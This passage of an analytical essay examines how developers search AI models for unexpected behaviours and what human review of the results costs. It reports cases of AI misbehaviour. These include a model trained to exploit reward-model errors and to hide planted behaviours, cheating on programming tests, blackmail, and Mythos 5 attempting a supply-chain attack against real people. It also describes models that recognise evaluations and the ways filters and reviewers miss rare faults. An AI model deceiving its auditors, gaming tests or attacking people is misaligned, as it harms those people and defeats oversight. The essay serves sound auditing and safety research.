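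The side-effect comparison looks the most promising, because a developer could have compared GPT-5.1 with its predecessor without knowing what to look for. But the habit may have been too rare for the comparison to catch. Suppose the word "goblin" went from appearing in 4 of every 10,000 replies to 11, in line with the rise OpenAI reported. The model that writes the hypotheses reads 20 replies from the new version, and there would be only about a 2% chance that any of them contained the word.

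The chance of seeing a goblin is higher if one group of prompts uses the "Nerdy" personality, where most of the goblins appeared. At the shares OpenAI reported, about 3% of Nerdy replies in this example would mention goblins, so a sample of 20 would have about a 45% chance of including at least one mention. But a hypothesis about goblins would still fail the test. Since 97% of Nerdy replies would contain no goblin, its AUC would be only about 0.51, below the roughly 0.57 of the weakest differences that passed in the experiments. Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures.

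A much simpler comparison might have worked. A program could count every word in a million replies from each version and list the words whose use had grown the most. In the same example, the number of replies with a goblin would rise from 400 to 1,100. The list would also contain many dull changes, so someone would have to read it and notice that the increase in goblins was odd. This method would help less with flattery, which a model can express in ordinary words.

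Heavy users of the models are still an important source of such discoveries. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a list that volunteers can add to, collects quirks, including the goblins, that are familiar to insiders but not obvious to others.

### Seeking variety or sampling widely

None of these tools works like novelty search or MAP-Elites. Chowdhury and colleagues describe two searches in WeirdChat, one that pushes prompts toward a behavior and one that tests a large number of prompts. The results are grouped into patterns afterward, so the grouping shows how varied they are but doesn't steer the search toward new ones.

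Bloom has a diversity setting. At 0.2, 50 conversations come from ten distinct scenarios, with five versions of each, and higher settings use more scenarios. The variety is still limited to what the auditor generates, and the target's behavior doesn't lead the search in new directions.

Pope and colleagues come closest to rewarding novelty. In an optional step, a model periodically summarizes the differences covered by earlier hypotheses and requests different ones. This encourages new descriptions of the answers the two versions have already given, but it doesn't produce new prompts. The researchers suggest that future work could also choose prompts based on where the two versions seem to differ most.

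SURF deliberately narrows its search by making attributes that have led to failures more likely in the next round. Murray and colleagues found that each search settles on different combinations of attributes, and they run 15 at once to get more variety. This is a reasonable approach, but separate runs can produce similar results. In the hockey experiment at Electronic Arts, 20 independent runs produced only two ways to score. Grouping SURF's 75 replies into patterns, as WeirdChat does, would show how much variety the 15 searches added.

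## Audits of models with a planted behavior

WeirdChat's search returned more than 1,000 oddities. Reviewers can count the false alarms by reading the results, but they can't count what the search missed, because nobody has a full list of a model's strange behaviors. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a behavior they choose and asking someone else to find it. The testers who planted bugs in two simple video games used the same idea.

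### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind, called an auditing game. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, for example that reward models overrate recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these errors. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, the documents described 52 errors and the training covered 47, but the model exploited the other five as well. It had apparently learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

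Four teams investigated the model without knowing this aim. Three could inspect its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. Such a game is hard to repeat, because people who have played it know the answer and few others have the skills to take part.

### From one investigator to many

AI agents can replay the auditing game from scratch as often as researchers like. In July 2025 Anthropic introduced an investigator agent that chats with the target model, searches its training data and examines its internal activity. The agent solved the game 13% of the time when working alone under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis.

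Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel from the same starting point and pooled their findings. Another agent started with ten of the investigators' reports, chosen at random, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a reading-group summary of Anthropic's full report. This approach solved the game 42% of the time.

Pooling probably helps because one report can cover what another misses. Suppose one investigator concludes that the model pushes bottled water, a second that it puts chocolate in every recipe, and a third that it avoids sending people to a doctor. Each has found a real habit but looked no further. An agent that reads all three reports has reason to ask what the habits have in common.

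The result suggests that a single investigation leaves a lot unexplored, but not that running more of them is the best use of the extra computation. Boyer reports that each investigation took three to eight hours, so eleven would total 33 to 88 hours if the final agent took as long as the others. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) treats parallel runs as a general way to use more computation and applies them to ordinary research tasks. A fair test would include one investigator given the same total hours, and a group of investigators that had to avoid each other's hypotheses, as the hockey attackers had to avoid each other's shots.

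Pooling also seems to have lost some correct answers. If each report had a 13% chance of containing the solution, the chance that at least one of the ten contained it would be

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$$

The final agent succeeded only 42% of the time, so it may often have seen the right answer but not chosen it. Both success rates come from a single target model, and Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game.

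Anthropic also built a red-teaming agent that searched more broadly. It tried each of 255 ideas for provoking bad behavior twice, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations. A person then had to review these, which would take five hours per model at five minutes each. The agent exposed seven of ten planted behaviors, which the researchers had written into the target's instructions rather than trained into the model. Boyer notes that the agent sometimes used those instructions to uncover the behavior, so this result may overstate how well the agent works.

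### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) extended the approach to 56 models and 14 behaviors. All the main models start from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the planted behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the situation. For example, one model subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

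The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents admitted to the behavior on about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations.

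A model that was concealing something might not confess so readily, so the researchers trained the models to stop confessing. The milder training used the models' own answers with the confessions edited out. The stricter training also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1%. The researchers combined each of 14 behaviors with two ways of planting it and two ways of suppressing confessions, which produced 56 models.

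The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It wrote 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An AI judge counted a run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

In the basic setup the agent could only chat with the target. Every other setup added one tool. Three of the tools depart from the usual exchange of messages:

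- In text completion, the target receives plain text with no chat format and continues it.
- In user sampling, the target writes the next message that a user might send.
- In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer.

Each of these had a manual and an assisted version. In the assisted version, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts, and the tool ran them all and returned every result. The agent could also use summaries from Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for turning written ideas into test conversations. "Honesty steering" altered the target's internal activity to push it toward honest answers.

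| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, manual | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Varied prompts are especially useful when a behavior has a narrow trigger. One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. An agent that never mentions Anthropic will see nothing wrong, and the basic agent rarely identified this behavior. With assisted user sampling, the target wrote users' messages, and some of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff from different AI companies and noticed the favoritism. With the milder training against confession, it identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the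 model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

The benchmark results support variety less strongly than the table suggests, because the assisted tools also gave the agent more evidence. The 25,000-token limit excluded tool output, so the agent could read a large batch of results without using much of its allowance. To isolate the value of variety, someone would have to compare a varied batch of prompts with an equally large batch of similar ones.

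The averages also combine very different results for the two kinds of model. Assisted text completion succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, which implies about 31% for models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behavior may reproduce them when asked to continue plain text, but few natural habits come with such documents.

### Why good tools did not always help

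Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having an AI judge check whether a tool's output would identify the planted behavior. Some tools that did well on this test did not make the agent more successful.

The agent often hardly used the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered manual text completion, it never tried the tool. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. The assisted versions helped partly because they did this work for the agent.

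Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered toward honesty often claimed faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Petri's summaries had a more mixed effect. They raised the number of runs in which the agent noticed excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64, but lowered the number in which it identified a model's strong concern for animals from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the basic agent. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was motivated by self-preservation.

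The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable features pointed to programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

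A person with a catalog of strange behaviors could have the same problems. The Petri result is the most worrying, because a list of suspicious conversations led the agent to investigate less on its own. As a precaution, some reviewers could talk to a model before they see what the search found. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may use their tools better, and Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest model available even in early 2026.

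### Are planted behaviors like natural ones?

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, while a natural fault may be more diffuse. But planted behaviors could also be harder to find, because the researchers trained the models to deny them, which nobody did for a natural behavior like ChatGPT's interest in goblins.

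AuditBench shows that audit success depends on how a model was trained, even when the 14 planted behaviors are the same. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stricter training. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who tested only the first group would therefore have recommended tools that barely help with the second, and nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a fault that nobody planted.

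Results on real models are mixed. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found Claude 4's "spiritual bliss" state, in which some long conversations drift into spiritual themes. The investigator agent got models to produce harmful content, but Boyer and Maxim AI both report that it missed subtler behavior such as blackmail, which Anthropic had already documented in the Claude 4 system card.

A more serious omission emerged in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The attack targeted real people who had no part in the test. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

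Researchers can address this uncertainty by planting behaviors in many different ways and reporting the full range of results, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend. They can also test a complete audit instead of a single tool. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models together. The pair identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so this success is encouraging only for detecting open sabotage. A failure would have been more informative, because an audit that misses an open saboteur can hardly be relied on to find a secret one.

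Developers could also test auditors on faults that arose naturally and that people discovered after release. For example, they could give an auditor the sycophantic GPT-4o from April 2025 and see whether the auditor notices the flattery. The auditor would have to be unaware of the episode, which rules out most people in the field and any AI agent whose training data included the news reports.

As with the planted game bugs, somebody has to think of each behavior first, but the searchers don't know what it is. A model that defends the dignity of furniture is about as unexpected to them as one that mentions goblins. The scoring is a bigger problem. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, and they note that an agent may report one of these instead of the planted behavior. The benchmark would count that as a failure, although it could be the kind of discovery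 that people need to judge. Reading a sample of the guesses marked wrong would show how often this happens.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects that someone is testing it, so even a thorough search could miss what it does in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

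A model that considers the possibility may not act on it. Anthropic's own audits include a closer measure, in which an AI judge reviewed the model's internal activity and scored whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the judge found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a developer cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

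Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation from the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Any harmful behaviors a search finds therefore still count as evidence, but finding none is less reassuring than it would be for a model that never suspected a test.

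Developers can try to make their tests harder to recognize. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (March 2026), Anthropic measured how easily audit transcripts could be told apart from real use, and studied whether giving the auditor material from real deployments made this harder. Realism may conflict with variety, because a search that rewards difference will drift toward prompts that no ordinary user would write, and a model is probably most likely to recognize those as tests. ReQueST handled a similar conflict with its adjustable weight on realism.

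Planted behaviors could also help measure this problem. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when a conversation appears to be real, then count how often each kind of search finds the misbehavior. The AuditBench model that praised only Anthropic researchers is a mild version of such a model, because its behavior depended on who appeared to be asking.

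## How the cases compare, and what coverage costs in reviewers' time

Planting a behavior lets researchers measure how often a search finds it. After a real search, someone also has to read the results, and most of the experiments provide little information about how much reading people did.

| Case | What the search varied | Who chose the descriptor or categories | Who judged | What people looked at | Kind of surprise |
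|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged robot | Gaits | Researchers | Simulator, then researchers | Not reported; at least one of 13,000 gaits | A gait they had thought impossible |
| Hockey goalie | Attackers | Researchers | Game score, then developers | Not reported; the main run returned 10 strategies | Mostly exploits that testers knew |
| Arm and two bottles | Bottle positions and steering | Researchers | Clock, then researchers | Not reported; about 1,600 scenarios in the archive | A new cause of a known failure |
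| Football team | Ball and player positions | Researchers | Game result, then researchers | Not reported; the clips with the highest regret | Bad habits nobody had listed |
| ReQueST with contractors | Imaginary episodes | Nobody; it had no grid | Contractors | Ten hours of clips | A trick that triggered a bonus |
| Rainbow Teaming | Prompts | Researchers | AI judge | 100 answers in one check, 400 prompts in another | Known harms reached by new wording |
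| Automated Capability Discovery | Tests | GPT-4o decided what was new | Programs and GPT-4o | Fewer than 1,320 survey ratings | Easy tasks that the model failed |
| WeirdChat | Prompts | Researchers chose five kinds of fault | AI judge, with rubrics that people corrected | Not reported | Known faults in odd places |
| Side-effect comparison | Descriptions of how two versions differ | A language model | A second model and a statistical test | At most eight descriptions per change | Effects nobody would have listed |
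| AuditBench | Conversations with altered models | Researchers planted 14 behaviors | AI judge | Not reported | None for the researchers |

The survey figure is an upper limit calculated from the survey's total cost. Lu and colleagues paid participants $0.25 per task and spent $329.25 in total, including fees, which would cover at most 1,317 ratings.

Where people had defined the faults beforehand, as in Rainbow Teaming and WeirdChat, the searches mostly found known kinds of fault in new settings. The strangest finds, such as the robot on its elbows and the unprompted references to Albania, came from searches for which nobody had listed the faults. Ten selected experiments can't establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect. Reviewers didn't clearly disagree in any of the ten experiments about whether to allow what they saw. The dispute over Claude reporting its users to the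 police came from Anthropic's own test scenarios, not from these searches.

### Hours per archive

The cost of reading an archive is the number of items multiplied by the minutes each one takes. The minutes below are assumptions.

| What reviewers read | Items | Assumed minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grid of 10 by 10 cells | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| A grid with five axes of ten | 100,000 | 3 | 5,000 |
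| Every WeirdChat transcript | 175,000 | 1 | about 2,900 |
| One transcript per WeirdChat pattern | 1,300 | 3 | 65 |

One person can read the small grid in a day. The five-axis grid would take one person two and a half years, and a second opinion on each cell would double that.

A minute is realistic for a short answer. Participants in the survey by Lu and colleagues took just under a minute per task, but they only had to fill in a form. Three minutes leaves time to think about a behavior that no rule covers and to write down a reason.

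Neither figure is realistic for AI agents that work for hours. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluation runs can use 100 million to a billion tokens per task. At three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading 100 million tokens would take about 5,200 hours, slightly longer than it would take to review the whole five-axis grid.

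Paying people to review tests can also cost about as much as finding them. In Automated Capability Discovery, the search cost about $0.34 for each test kept, slightly more than a participant was paid to rate one. Expert reviewers would cost several times as much, so paying them would cost more than the search.

### Reading one example from each group

Reading one transcript per WeirdChat pattern saves more than 2,800 hours, but it can miss worse behavior elsewhere in the pattern, which contains about 135 transcripts on average. If 10% of a pattern's transcripts show something worse than the rest, a reviewer who reads one at random has a 10% chance of seeing it. Reading five raises the chance to 41%, and it takes 22 to reach 90%. Reading 22 from every pattern, at three minutes each, would take 1,430 hours.

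A MAP-Elites cell holds the highest-scoring example the search found for it, not a random one. In Rainbow Teaming, that is the prompt that drew the most unsafe answer, so a reviewer sees how bad the answers can get but not what is typical. On a grid of robot gaits, it is the fastest gait, so the search has already discarded a slower gait in the same cell that damages the floor.

Reviewers also can't spot habits such as the goblins from a single example, because these stand out only across many replies. For some behaviors, then, reviewers should skim many examples instead of reading one carefully.

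*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends several compromises for long transcripts. Reviewers can read only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of a striking moment. They can also choose transcripts of different lengths and look closely at runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut. The guide still advises reading some transcripts in full. The compromises save time, but they require reviewers to guess where the trouble will be, so reviewers who use all of them could still miss a fault in the middle of an ordinary-looking transcript.

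### What an AI filter keeps from reviewers

Developers can have an AI judge read everything and pass only the suspicious items to people. Suppose a search returns 10,000 behaviors, 50 of which are bad. The filter flags 80% of the bad ones (its recall) and 5% of the acceptable ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags

$$0.80 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 9{,}950 \approx 40 + 498 = 538$$

behaviors. Reviewers read about 540 instead of 10,000, which takes 27 hours instead of 500 at three minutes each. Only 40 of the 540 are bad, and people never see the other ten bad ones.

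Most of the flagged items are false alarms, as with the advice about ice, because acceptable behaviors far outnumber unacceptable ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave people about 140 items to read, but they would still never see the ten.

Real filters can do much worse. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners to look for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents, such as answers the agent could look up, and compared the scanners with human graders. The table applies some of the scanners' error rates to the same 10,000 behaviors.

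| Filter | Recall | False alarms | Items to read | Bad ones among them | Bad ones never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 5% | 540 | 40 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4, tasks open to guessing | 93% | 14% | 1,440 | 47 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, accessible answers | 70% | 16% | 1,630 | 35 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, accessible answers | 42% | 5% | 520 | 21 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, broken tools | 17% | 8% | 800 | 9 | 41 |

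These scanners looked for faults in tests, not for misbehavior, and Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximize their performance. Still, the range is a good reason to measure a filter before trusting it. When the team counted an item as flagged if either of two models had flagged it, recall for accessible answers rose only to 75%, and the false-alarm rate rose to 20%.

Measuring recall takes a lot of reading. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed violations. People must screen about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains a violation, and 20,000 if the rate is one in 200, as in the example. The team saved time by having people read similar numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, then weighting the results to reflect the whole collection. Even so, they struggled to reach 100, and their estimates remained imprecise. Their graders may also have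 missed violations, in which case the true recall is lower than the table shows.

To look for the ten missing behaviors, a reviewer could read a random 500 of the roughly 9,460 unflagged ones. That would take 25 hours and have about a 58% chance of finding none of them. Checking with planted behaviors takes less time, at least for behaviors that resemble the planted ones.

The calculation also assumes that someone has defined "bad". For behavior that no one has judged, a filter's recall is unknown and may be close to zero. A second filter that flags unusual behavior could partly help, but what counts as unusual then depends on the model doing the flagging.

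### People miss what they rarely see

The arithmetic so far depends on reviewers recognizing every bad behavior they read about. Research on visual search gives reason to doubt that they will. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for weapons and tools in simulated X-rays of baggage. The volunteers' miss rate was about four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

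Experts make the same mistake. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work but 12% of the same cancers in the session.

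An AI filter raises the overall share of bad items that reviewers see, but they may still miss the rare kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who often sees dangerous medical advice may still overlook the one model that switches to Russian.

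The effect doesn't appear in every study, and its causes are disputed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses happen because people get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too soon. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes misses to drifting attention. That explanation would readily apply to reading thousands of chatbot replies, which is at least as monotonous as looking at bags.

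Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review remedies that failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Becker and colleagues reduced the effect by adding 50 known targets to 250 ordinary trials and telling people after each known target that it had been there. But the benefit depended on how often the known targets were of the same kind as the real ones. Planting flattery among the transcripts might therefore make reviewers better at noticing flattery, but would probably do little to help them notice a behavior nobody has thought of.

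Another remedy they describe may suit this problem better. In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, people picked the item that most resembled a target instead of saying whether one was present, and they no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. Reviewers of an archive could use this method by picking the strangest of every ten replies and setting it aside, though it would be useless at an airport, where screeners would pick a suspect item from every bag. But when other researchers had people pick an item and then decide whether it really was a target, people again missed more of the rare ones. A second reviewer who saw only the chosen replies might do better, but nobody seems to have tried this with chatbot transcripts.

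### Reviewers of AI output

Direct evidence about people who review AI output is scarce and not encouraging. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If reviewers caught the same share of the 40 bad behaviors that the filter passed on, they would recognize 10 to 13 of the original 50. At the radiologists' rate in normal work, they would recognize 28.

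Seeing an AI's verdict first can make a review less independent. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author checked 90 records of AI agents at work while able to see the automatic labels, and for 67 records confirmed every label in a single step. The paper acknowledges that this favors agreement. It also shows that a high rate of agreement means little when a behavior is rare. On one question the reviewer answered "no" for 75 of 81 records, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time.

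AI reviewers may also check less carefully when problems are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked drafts that contained figures from company accounts, after being told how common errors were. It looked up about five fewer figures for each tenfold drop in the error rate. Fewer lookups can mean more missed defects. In a related test, the model caught 32% of defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment did not involve people, but it suggests that having a model do the first reading does not avoid the problem.

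AI companies already depend on this kind of review to watch the agents they use internally. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its most-used internal platform. AI monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after further automatic filtering and summarizing. At three minutes each, the 50 take two and a half hours. Reading every flagged transcript would take 5,000 hours a week, the work of about 125 full-time reviewers.

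Reading 50 may be reasonable if the automatic stages choose well, but Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the people who review what those stages select. Anthropic reported that it had not extensively evaluated its summarizing and human review, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both monitors and people. Airport security already does something similar when it projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. A team that reviews search results could run such a test in an afternoon by mixing in a few known bad behaviors. The test would probably overstate how much reviewers normally catch, since people are more careful when they suspect a test.

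### When to stop

A reviewer who keeps finding new kinds of behavior should probably continue, and one who sees only repeats should probably stop. The Good-Turing estimate, from statistics, turns this into a number. If $n$ is the number of items read so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next item will be of a new kind is about

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

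To see why, imagine that each of the $n$ items in turn had come last. It would have been new only if it was the only item of its kind, as exactly $f_1$ items are.

Suppose a reviewer has read 200 replies and 30 kinds have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next reply is a new kind is 30/200, or 15%, so finding one should take about seven more replies, or 20 minutes at three minutes each. If 12 kinds have appeared exactly once after 600 replies, the estimate falls to 2%, and finding a new kind should take about 50 more replies, or two and a half hours. The team can then decide whether one more kind is worth that much time. A reviewer who sorts more finely, for example by counting every odd metaphor as a separate kind, will have more kinds that appeared exactly once and will keep reading longer.

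The estimate assumes that every item is drawn independently from the same source. An archive violates this assumption because the search has already removed most repeats. If a reviewer treats each cell of a full 10-by-10 grid as a kind, each of the 100 kinds appears once, so the estimate is 100% however thorough the search was. The reviewer would need to count all the candidates the search generated, including those it discarded.

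Even then, an adaptive search keeps changing its source. SURF, for example, gives more weight to features of prompts that have already caused failures. Its later prompts keep triggering the same few faults, so the estimate falls even though the search may have explored very little. A search that rewards novelty can instead keep the estimate high by producing trivial variations.

The computer scientist Marcel Böhme has worked on the same problem in fuzzing, a method of testing software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In 2018 he proposed treating a program's behaviors as species and the inputs as a biologist's samples, which let testers use estimates like Good-Turing. But many fuzzers adapt as they run, saving any input that reaches a new part of the program and making further changes to it, so the chance of reaching a particular bug grows over time. In 2021 Böhme and two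 colleagues showed that this makes the ordinary estimates far too optimistic. An engineer who relied on them might stop a test that needed to run many times longer. The three also developed estimates that correct for the change.

Their work also gives an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug. If every new bug requires the program to do something new, that chance cannot exceed the chance of finding any new behavior. The same limit would apply to chatbots, as long as every new kind of harm counts as a new kind of behavior. New behavior is much easier to detect with fuzzers, because a computer can record exactly which parts of a program have run. Deciding whether two chatbot replies are of the same kind takes a person, or a model whose judgment someone has checked.

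Among the searches that tested chatbots, only Automated Capability Discovery reports figures that help in deciding when to stop. After 5,000 attempts, GPT-4o still accepted about 20% of proposals as new, so the search had not run out by GPT-4o's standards. The 20% is not a Good-Turing estimate, because the proposing model saw earlier tests and had instructions to write something different. A developer who wanted a sounder estimate could pause the search periodically, draw a few hundred prompts by a fixed method that ignores earlier finds, and apply the Good-Turing formula to those. The estimate would be valid only for that method of drawing prompts.

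### Searching or sampling real use

Reading one transcript per WeirdChat pattern takes 65 hours. In the same time, reviewers could read 1,300 random replies from real conversations. That sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given behavior that occurs in more than about 0.23% of replies. It would also show roughly how common each behavior is, which a search cannot do because it selects its own prompts.

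Sampling is the better choice for common faults, including mild ones that affect many people. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would have appeared often in a random sample. Sampling also needs few transcripts when the question is only whether a fault is widespread. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 transcripts without a violation are enough to rule out a rate above 5%, if the people grading them catch 80% of violations. A scanner that catches only half would have to check about 120.

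Sampling becomes impractical when faults are rare. To have a 95% chance of including a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 replies, reviewers must read about 30,000 replies, which takes 1,500 hours. If the behavior occurs once in a million replies, the sample of 1,300 has about a 0.1% chance of containing it, yet a chatbot that writes 100 million replies a day would produce it 100 times a day. Searching makes more sense than sampling when such a behavior is dangerous. It also makes more sense for faults that attackers would provoke on purpose, since those faults may hardly ever occur in ordinary use.

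The goblin case falls in between. If 11 replies in 10,000 contained a goblin, as in the earlier example, a sample of 1,300 would probably include one or two such replies. The reviewer would see the behavior but might not recognize it as a habit.

Before release, there is no real use to sample. A developer can instead give the new model prompts that users sent to the previous version, as far as users' privacy allows, and read a random selection of the answers. This works less well when people will use the new model differently, for example because it can now send email. It also shows only how the model responds to existing conversations, not where new ones might lead.

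If reviewers have a fixed number of hours, it seems sensible to divide them between the random sample and the search. They can start with the random sample, which takes little preparation and exposes the common faults, and then use the search to find rare and severe ones. An AI judge could then look through a large collection of real conversations for each behavior the search found, to show which ones users already encounter. At such low rates, the judge's false alarms would matter a great deal, so people would have to check a sample of the matches.

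### Predicting what people would say

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) anticipated much of this problem in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They considered letting people steer an open-ended search by selecting candidates, changing the rewards as it runs, or stopping an agent that causes trouble. An earlier experiment had shown that human input could make novelty search more efficient, and they hoped it might also make the results safer. But they warned that such a search "can be intractably expensive due to its dependence on human input". To make it practical, researchers would have to learn which kinds of input help most.

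They suggested testing whether a learned model of human preferences could replace people in guiding the search. Such models had already worked in reinforcement learning with a fixed goal. Suppose people judge 1,000 cells of the five-axis grid, at three minutes each, and a model trained on their verdicts predicts the rest. If people also judge the 5% of cells where the model's predictions are uncertain, they would spend about 300 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours to judge every cell.

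ReQueST and the methods that learn from similarity judgments have since tested parts of this idea on small problems. Their results support it where people already know what they want. Behaviors that people have not yet judged are harder, because a preference model learns from judgments people have already made. Its predictions should be least reliable for behaviors unlike any in its training data, and they may still be confident.

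Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the behaviors that the model confidently approved, sampling more heavily from those that differ most from anything people have judged. Reading 1,000 of them would add 50 hours to the 300.
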